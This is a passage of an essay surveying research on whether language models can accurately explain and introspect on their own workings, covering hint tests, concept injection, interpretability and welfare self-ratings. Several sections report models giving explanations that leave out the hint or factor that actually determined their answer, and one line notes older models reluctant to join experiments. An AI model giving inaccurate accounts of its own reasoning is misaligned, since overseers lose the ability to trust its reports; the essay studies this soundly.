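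Like the typist, the model is good at the task but describes poorly how it does it. Its account more closely resembles the ball catchers' accounts of their gaze, though, because it was complete but wrong.

A more important difference between the typist and Claude 3.5 Haiku is where their explanations come from. What she can say about the keyboard comes at least partly from her own typing. The model learned to add by getting better at predicting digits, and learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, which Lindsey and colleagues stress is a different process. Its account correctly describes how schoolchildren add, but nothing in its training required the account to be true of the model as well. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because there is no reason to think that the model ever carried the 1. Calling the answer confabulation is also doubtful,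 since people who confabulate are sincere.

The model may describe the school method partly because of how the question is normally used. In a maths lesson, people who ask "How did you get that?" often want working that somebody else can check. The school method is a good answer to that request, and is false only as an account of how the model got its result.

### Hints that explanations leave out

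Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In early tests of faithfulness, researchers added a hint to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. Turpin and colleagues published such a test in 2023. In 2025, Chua and Evans applied the idea to DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models, and Chen and colleagues also tested reasoning models. These tests showed that explanations can systematically leave out what determined the answer.

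In a recent experiment by Eftekharizadeh, each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The sentence raised the share of answers choosing that option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. Yet in three of the four models studied, explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and in the fourth, 6.4 per cent.

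A researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their word pairs. Without the hint, the models chose the expert's wrong option about 22 per cent of the time. So roughly a quarter of the answers that agreed with the expert can be explained without the hint's influence, which is far too few to account for all the explanations that left out the hint.

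However, all three named models are small. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such hints mislead capable models less and less often. Tests that depend on these hints become uninformative for models that are rarely misled by them.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Mayne and colleagues instead test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. For example, a faithful explanation of why a model judged that one patient has heart disease should help predict its judgement of a similar patient. They studied 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The cases in each pair usually differed in only one or two details. Five predictor models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini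 and Gemini 3 Flash) received the first case and the studied model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

If the predictors' accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent provides 10 of a possible 30 points, or a third. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. In plain accuracy, that is a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations helped most with predictions about diabetes (42.8 per cent) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent).

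Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened with 15.1 per cent of explanations from Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7 per cent from GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent from Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

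Even if a model's explanations are honest, it can be hard to predict because it doesn't always answer the same question the same way. Mayne and colleagues checked this for two models. For Qwen3-32B, an ideal predictor that always named the model's most common answer would have scored 77.8 per cent, while the model's explanations scored 35.6 per cent. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the explanations' shortfall from 100 per cent.

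As with the women who rated a job applicant, a useful explanation need not come from special access. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were slightly better in all five families. The advantage was largest for the GPT-5 models, at 35.9 per cent against 31.7, and smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0 against 33.2. So explanations from a model that had seen only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

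Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence of privileged access. Some models may have gained their advantage by rereading reasoning they had written out, though the Gemma 3 models write none and still had a small advantage. But the same network produces both the decision and the explanation, so a model that gives age a lot of weight in diagnosing heart disease may mention age whenever it writes about heart disease. It could then do better than an outsider without consulting its decision. In some cases the explanation also came before the answer and could have influenced it.

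### What a transcript cannot show

When a model follows an expert's hint and then defends its answer without mentioning the expert, the forward passes that produced the explanation may not have used the hint, or they may have used it without naming it, for instance to select arguments for the expert's option. Eftekharizadeh points out that both cases would produce the same transcript, so reading more transcripts cannot show which one occurred. Transcripts of true explanations are ambiguous too, because a model may arrive at a true explanation by common sense.

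Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose checking whether the decision and the report depend on the same parts of the network. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers gave each character random weights for these attributes and never stated them in training, so the model could not guess them from common sense. They then asked the model in a separate conversation what the weights were.

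Partway through training, the model's choices fitted the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly fitted its choices (0.25). Later, its choices fitted the weights only a little better (0.92), but its reports fitted its choices much better (0.83), although nobody had trained it to report anything. Fitts and Posner described the reverse in people, who can say less about a skill as they practise it.

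The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. The later version stored them five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already had some mechanism for putting information into words, which could use the preferences only if they were stored early enough. They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which reported its preferences poorly after ordinary training. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, it reported them much better. This is good evidence that a network can store information where it guides choices but can't be used in reports.

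They then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that chose about equally well. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained component contributed to deciding and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. Researchers can apply this test without understanding or trusting a model's reports. But all the accurate reporters were built on one late version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on one early version, so the test may have picked up something else that changed during training.

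A part of the network may also matter to both tasks because it matters to almost everything the model writes. To control for this, Eftekharizadeh proposes that researchers who claim an explanation uses a hint should repeat their whole procedure after scrambling the labels that record which option the hint named. Only an effect larger than the one obtained with scrambled labels can be attributed to the hint. In Eftekharizadeh's strongest case, a pattern of activity tracked the hint almost perfectly, and altering it had a clear effect when the model explained itself. Altering a pattern fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect.

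None of the methods passed its control in the three small models. In a fourth model, one measure passed, but the real and control interventions had altered the network by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes that nobody has established that these explanations use the hint. The paper rightly does not conclude that they ignore it, because they could use it by a route that the experiments did not test.

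### Training a model on its own workings

If models explain themselves badly because they learned to explain from human writing, researchers could train them on correct accounts of their own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), using answers from interpretability tools. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B: what sort of text activates a given internal feature, how altering an internal state would affect the output, and whether removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change the answer.

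For the first kind, they fed the feature into the model that had to describe it. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". They scored descriptions of features that had not come up in training and of whole internal states, which the training had not covered. The two columns use different measures, both out of 100.

| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole internal states |
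|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training helped a lot with features and much less with whole states. Llama-3.1-8B also described itself better than either Qwen3-8B or a Llama model almost nine times its size described it. Li and colleagues found similar results for the other two kinds of question, and call this advantage privileged access.

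But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B. Any model whose internal format is similar enough seems to have the advantage, even if it isn't the model under study. The large model's scores support this. It scored 74.1 with a prepared translation between the two models' formats, but 63.9 without one. So a good part of the apparent self-knowledge may be the ability to read a similar format without translation.

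Describing a feature that a researcher supplies is also easier than finding out which features produced an answer. A model trained this way could perhaps recognise the feature for adding 6 and 9, but to explain how it got 95, it would first have to pick that feature out of thousands. The question about removing a hint is closer to what users want to know, because a correct answer would reveal the influence that ordinary explanations leave out.

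### What a model can put into words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts planning where to go shopping, which people can describe, with adjusting their posture, which they mostly can't. It summarises *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which looks for a similar division inside language models. The study mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with further tests on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The term "workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once.

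They began by measuring how a small change to the model's internal state h at layer ℓ affects the final state, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this over a thousand prompts, and over the current word and all later ones:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

With J_ℓ, researchers can list the words that any internal state generally makes the model more likely to produce, even if the model is about to write something else. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

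These word-like patterns typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the model's representation of a concept. But when the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, swapping in the word-like patterns for a different item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped everything else.

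Line breaks provide the closest parallel to the typist. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it starts each new line at about the right place, so it must keep track of the length. No numbers appear among the word-like patterns while it does this, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties doesn't change where the line breaks. Numbers do appear when someone asks how long the line is. In one case the model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

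The experiment shows that the model can break lines correctly without having the length in a form it can report. The number it gives when asked may not be the one that guided the breaks, because the question may have prompted it to work out the length in a new form. A defender of the weaker KK principle therefore can't take the answer as proof that the model was in a position to report the length all along and only needed to be asked.

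Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest word-like patterns at each point in the text. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at problems like the one about the spider. The researchers call the tasks it could still do "automatic", and admit that this matches human automaticity only partly. The label needs independent evidence, as with the two loops of typing.

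The method finds only concepts whose name is a single token, so it splits "prompt injection" into two words, and it doesn't show how the concepts relate. Some of its lists make no sense. The company that makes the models also did the work, though the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* how the report changed partly in response to their questions.

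Even a perfect list of the contents a model can report would not describe how the model works. When Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its word-like patterns include 21, then 42, then 49, in successive layers. It might therefore be able to report truthfully that it went through 21 and 42, and still give the schoolbook account of how it added 4 and 17, even if it added them another way.

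## Can a language model tell what it knows and what state it is in?

People can usually say whether they remember a name, even if they have no idea how they remember it. A language model might likewise be right about which facts it knows, even if it misdescribes how it adds numbers. Researchers can test whether a model knows what it knows by asking it a question, asking whether it knows the answer, and marking both replies.

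In an early attempt, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as the model's confidence. According to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), models could accurately estimate whether an answer to a multiple-choice question was correct.

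A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. A model that gets 70 per cent of all questions right and is always 70 per cent confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. That requires metacognitive sensitivity, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

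### Right answers that a model never gives

A model's internal states can separate right answers from wrong ones better than its replies do. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three small models. The answers were hard to guess, such as the name of someone's spouse. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They scored every answer by how likely the model was to write it and by how likely the model was to call it true when asked. They also scored it with a classifier, a simple program trained on other questions to tell from the model's internal states whether an answer was correct.

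Knowledge of a fact is measured as the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. If the right spouse outscores three of four wrong candidates, the result is 0.75. The classifier's scores showed an average of 40 per cent more knowledge than any score based on the model's output (57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama). For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

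Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. This resembles the case of Radford's examinee, Jean, but Jean came up with the dates himself, whereas here the researchers supplied the answer and a program outside the model picked it out. If the information affects neither what the model answers nor what it calls true, it seems generous to say that the model knows the fact, so these cases are weak counterexamples to the KK principle.

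A model can also separate what it knows from what it does not without ever outputting "I don't know". In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, a small company study, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on Classical Chinese. They then gave it descriptions of historical events, some real and some invented, and measured perplexity, which is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability. Perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones, and 133 for real people doing invented things, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. Some of this difference may come from familiar phrases, because parts of the real descriptions occurred often in the training text.

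The model wrote phrases such as "this foolish minister does not know" in reply to 8.3 per cent of familiar questions and 3.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, ministers say this out of politeness before giving a confident answer. The difference is weak evidence on its own because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. But Chen and colleagues tested eight models across three languages and found that none expressed uncertainty usefully. A model evidently learns "I don't know" as something people write, and needs further training to connect the phrase to what it knows.

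### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to supply that training. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, so that it could not check what it had written. They made many copies of the model with small random changes, scored each copy, and adjusted the model towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned 1 point whenever it said it did not know the answer. If it said it knew, it earned 2 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. If they had rewarded only agreement between the two replies, a model could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrongly and saying it knew none of the answers.

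They used d′ from signal detection theory to compare how often a model answers "yes, I know" for questions it gets right with how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. The percentages below follow from the rates they report.

| Model | Says it knows, when right | Says it knows, when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
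| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after training | 69% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash's two replies agreed on 91 per cent of the questions, more than any other model's. But it answered 93 per cent correctly and nearly always replied that it knew the answer, so the agreement shows little about whether it could tell which questions it would get wrong.

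Training made both small models about as sensitive as the large commercial ones, and the improvement carried over to other question sets and languages. The Qwen model also answered more questions correctly after training (51 per cent, up from 36), and this d′, unlike the meta-d′ ratio used with people, is not adjusted for accuracy. But greater accuracy probably does not explain the gain in sensitivity, because the commercial models were far more accurate and their d′ was no higher.

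Researchers still disagree about how well language models can tell what they know and what state they are in. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes studies that reach opposite conclusions and points out that the field has no agreed definition of metacognition.

### "I know this" from a familiar name

A model could do well on Park's test without consulting its knowledge of the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions research that has identified circuits for distinguishing known people and things from unknown ones. In the simplest such circuit, the model would say "I don't know" by default, and a name that was common in its training text would switch that reply off. This circuit would not check whether the model has stored the particular fact. If someone asked which school a famous footballer's grandmother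 went to, the model would claim to know because the footballer is famous, and might then make up a school.

The circuit would usually be right, though, because models tend to have more facts about names that come up often. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are about familiar names, and the model can answer 40 of those but only 5 of the rest. If it claims to know the answer whenever the name is familiar, it does so for 89 per cent of the questions it can answer and 18 per cent of those it can't. Its d′ would be about 2.1, twice the best score in the table.

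*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites work by the psychologist Asher Koriat suggesting that people may use the same shortcut, judging their own memory by how familiar something feels. A reliabilist could still count a true "I know this" as second-order knowledge, since familiarity is a fairly reliable sign of knowing. But an outsider who knew which names were famous could make the same judgement.

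Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by first teaching models made-up facts, so that a general sense of what is famous could not help. Afterwards, the models were better at judging their knowledge of these facts too. This weakens that explanation, but a model that learns a made-up fact also becomes familiar with the names in it.

### Does a model know itself better than other models do?

Ashuach and colleagues tested for privileged access by training classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's own internal states as it processed the question, and others used a different model's states on the same question. Across all the questions, the classifiers using a different model's states predicted just as well for mathematics, and for two of the three models they also did so for factual questions.

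But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions. If the second model's states showed perfectly whether it would be right, they would also correctly predict whether the first model would be right 80 per cent of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

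This selection favours the model's own states because it keeps exactly the questions on which the other model's success is misleading. But the mathematics questions went through the same selection and showed no advantage, probably because models differ in which facts they have stored, while any model can pick up signs that a mathematics problem is hard.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models that take images as well as text to predict their accuracy on whole kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, instead of on single questions. The 26 open models they analysed predicted an average accuracy of 84 per cent and achieved 72. When two kinds of task were compared, the models' predictions identified the harder one only 52 per cent of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94 per cent of the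 time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost perfectly (86 per cent against 87), but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, where it got 94 per cent.

Perhaps the models had information about their weaknesses that they did not report. Kim and Moon looked for it in the internal states of three models just before the models made their predictions. After allowing for what is hard for every model, they found that a model's own states revealed its particular weaknesses no better than other models' states did. They trained each classifier on only about 23 kinds of task, so they could have missed a weak signal.

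Once the models began answering, the probabilities they gave to their own answers followed their particular strengths and weaknesses to some extent. Kim and Moon averaged these probabilities over five questions of each kind and found a correlation of 0.26, compared with −0.01 for other models' probabilities. The confidence that the models stated in words right after answering reflected little of this information (0.13). Kirley's out-of-practice pianist also had to try before she knew, but she could then say what she had learned.

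Other researchers have tested what models say about themselves. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as what they would choose in a hypothetical situation. According to Singh and colleagues, each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. Geiping's *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports that Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such privileged access when they asked models about language in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025).

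These results need not conflict. Binder's models had been trained to predict their own behaviour, and their advantage was often limited to simple tasks. Models also share much of their knowledge of language. If nearly all of them judge "the keys is on the table" to be ungrammatical, one model can predict another's judgement as accurately as its own, just as agreement between models hid the advantage on factual questions.

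Even Binder's result does not require a model to inspect itself. A model could predict its choice by working through it as if it were real and reporting the outcome. Evans's method for finding out what one believes is similar. Working through the choice gives the model an advantage over other models in predicting it, because they would choose differently, but the model does not have to examine itself to do this.

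### Planting a thought

Lindsey sets four requirements for calling a model's report about its internal state introspective.

1. Accuracy. The report is true.
2. Grounding. The report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that says it is a neural network because it learned to say so is accurate but fails this requirement.
3. Internality. The influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that concludes it is obsessed with the sea because its last three sentences mention the sea could be reading itself as a stranger would.
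4. Metacognitive representation. The model registers *that* it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". It has named the concept without first recognising anything about itself.

He tested Claude models by planting concepts in their internal states, a method he calls concept injection. To find the pattern for "dust", he recorded the model's state after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model wrote its reply, he added the "dust" pattern to its states at one layer. In control trials he added nothing.

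A reply counted as a success only if it made sense, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept. With injection at the best layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network) and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm.

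To check whether the injected patterns just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. A model inclined to write about dust might also have claimed to detect a thought because that let it mention dust. So Lindsey changed the instructions to let the model name any concept after saying no, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials. But when he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection.

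In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's states from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer depended on a record of its earlier states, which Lindsey had altered, whereas people with choice blindness seemed to go by the photograph in front of them.

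The injection experiments meet the grounding requirement by design, and the early detection supports internality. Lindsey admits he has only indirect evidence for the fourth requirement.

### Tampered with, or just unusual?

Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's result does not show that a model can detect interference with its states, because in his trials the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered it. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its internal states directly. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions that explained the difference. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because they had no way to alter those models' states.

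They also doubt that good detection would show that the fourth requirement is met. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network passed a threshold, and it might detect every injection without representing anything about itself.

The second objection seems stronger than the first. A man who blames his medicine for feeling strange, when the real cause is bad news, is wrong about the cause but still knows that he feels strange. Similarly, a model that mistakes a loaded prompt for an injection may still have detected something about its own state.

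*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of how such a report comes about. The researchers marked ten words in a text and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to name the position of the injection or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. The text was the same either way, so the model could not find the position by reading it.

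| Model | Names the right position (chance 10%) | Says "none" when there is no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

They used only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so arbitrary concepts would probably give lower scores. Llama also gave false alarms in more than a third of the trials without an injection, whereas Lindsey found none in 100. But with random patterns of the same strength, the models did worse than chance at finding the position, so they were not just detecting that something large had changed.

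Zou and colleagues traced the reports to attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. About 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the position. So a network can have information about its own state available to report and still answer that nothing happened.

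This is better evidence than a success rate because it shows which parts of the network produce the report. But the objection about the threshold still applies. Many burglar alarms have one part that triggers the bell and another that indicates which room set it off, and nobody thinks they are self-aware.

### Questions about a model that have checkable answers

Geiping proposes to study what he calls proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are, which is easier to verify than introspection. For a report to count, the state it describes must exist whether or not the model reports it, and must not be visible in the model's text. When the state changes naturally, the report must change with it, even if the text stays the same.

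Many recent models contain layers made up of sub-networks called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping trained models on questions such as which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Ordinary training never shows a model the answer, and in a model with 256 experts per layer a random guess would be right 0.4 per cent of the time. Geiping reports that the models learned to answer several kinds of question without losing other abilities.

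A model could answer such questions correctly by learning that "cat" usually goes to a particular expert, and an outsider with a good table of words and experts could do the same. Geiping tries to prevent this by always training the model on answers that match its current states, because out-of-date answers would teach it to infer its states from the text. A model that passes might still lack a separate mechanism for monitoring itself, and Geiping deliberately leaves open whether it has one.

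### When the question changes the state

Researchers also ask models to rate their own states with numbers, including in welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested what such ratings measure. They recorded eight models in 100 conversations of ten turns each. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked this in a side branch of the conversation, which they then discarded.

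For comparison with the ratings, they found the difference between a model's internal states when it wrote as if happy and when it wrote as if sad, and did the same for the other three. This measures a pattern that goes with happy writing, whether or not the model feels anything. When they changed the strength of one of these patterns, another language model could tell from the replies which way they had changed it in 63 to 97 per cent of cases.

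Over the ten turns, measured happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. Even where a rating was reliably linked to the state before the question, that state explained on average only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for the state at the start of the model's answer. Martorell and Bianchi attribute the difference to the question, which shifted the measured state by about three standard deviations compared with the next ordinary message in the conversation. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

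Strengthening a pattern usually moved the rating in the expected direction, so the ratings depend partly on the model's states. But they mostly reflect the state the question just produced. The rating was linked more closely to the pattern for that feeling than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and feeling. Larger models were no better, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

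A model could still use attention to read its states from before the question, as Opus 4.1 seems to have done when it accepted "bread" as its own word. The ratings show little evidence of this.

### Self-reports and moral status

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as people do. Whether a language model has moral status may depend on whether it can suffer, and asking it doesn't help much if it has learned from human writing how people answer. In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to make such self-reports better evidence. As Geiping explains their proposal, researchers would train models on questions about themselves that have checkable answers, hoping this would also make their answers to uncheckable questions more trustworthy.

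The training looks feasible, since Geiping's models learned to report on their experts and Park's learned to report which trivia they knew. It is much less certain that the training would carry over to questions about suffering. Park's training carried over to new questions and languages. But when Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy, the models learned roughly how accurate they were overall, not which new kinds of task would be hard for them in particular. Lindsey found that detecting an injected thought and disowning "bread" depended most on different layers. If a model uses a separate mechanism for each kind of report, training it on one kind may not improve the others.

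Even with perfect transfer, a model's accurate report that its "sad" pattern was active would not settle whether it felt sad, just as GY's correct answers do not settle whether he has visual experience on his blind side. Lindsey explicitly sets aside the question of subjective experience.

For now, a welfare rating is mainly evidence about the model's state after someone has asked for the rating. A model's denials of inner states are no more reliable than its claims to have them. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's experiments, and versions of them trained to refuse less often did better. A model that says it has no feelings may just have learned to answer that way.
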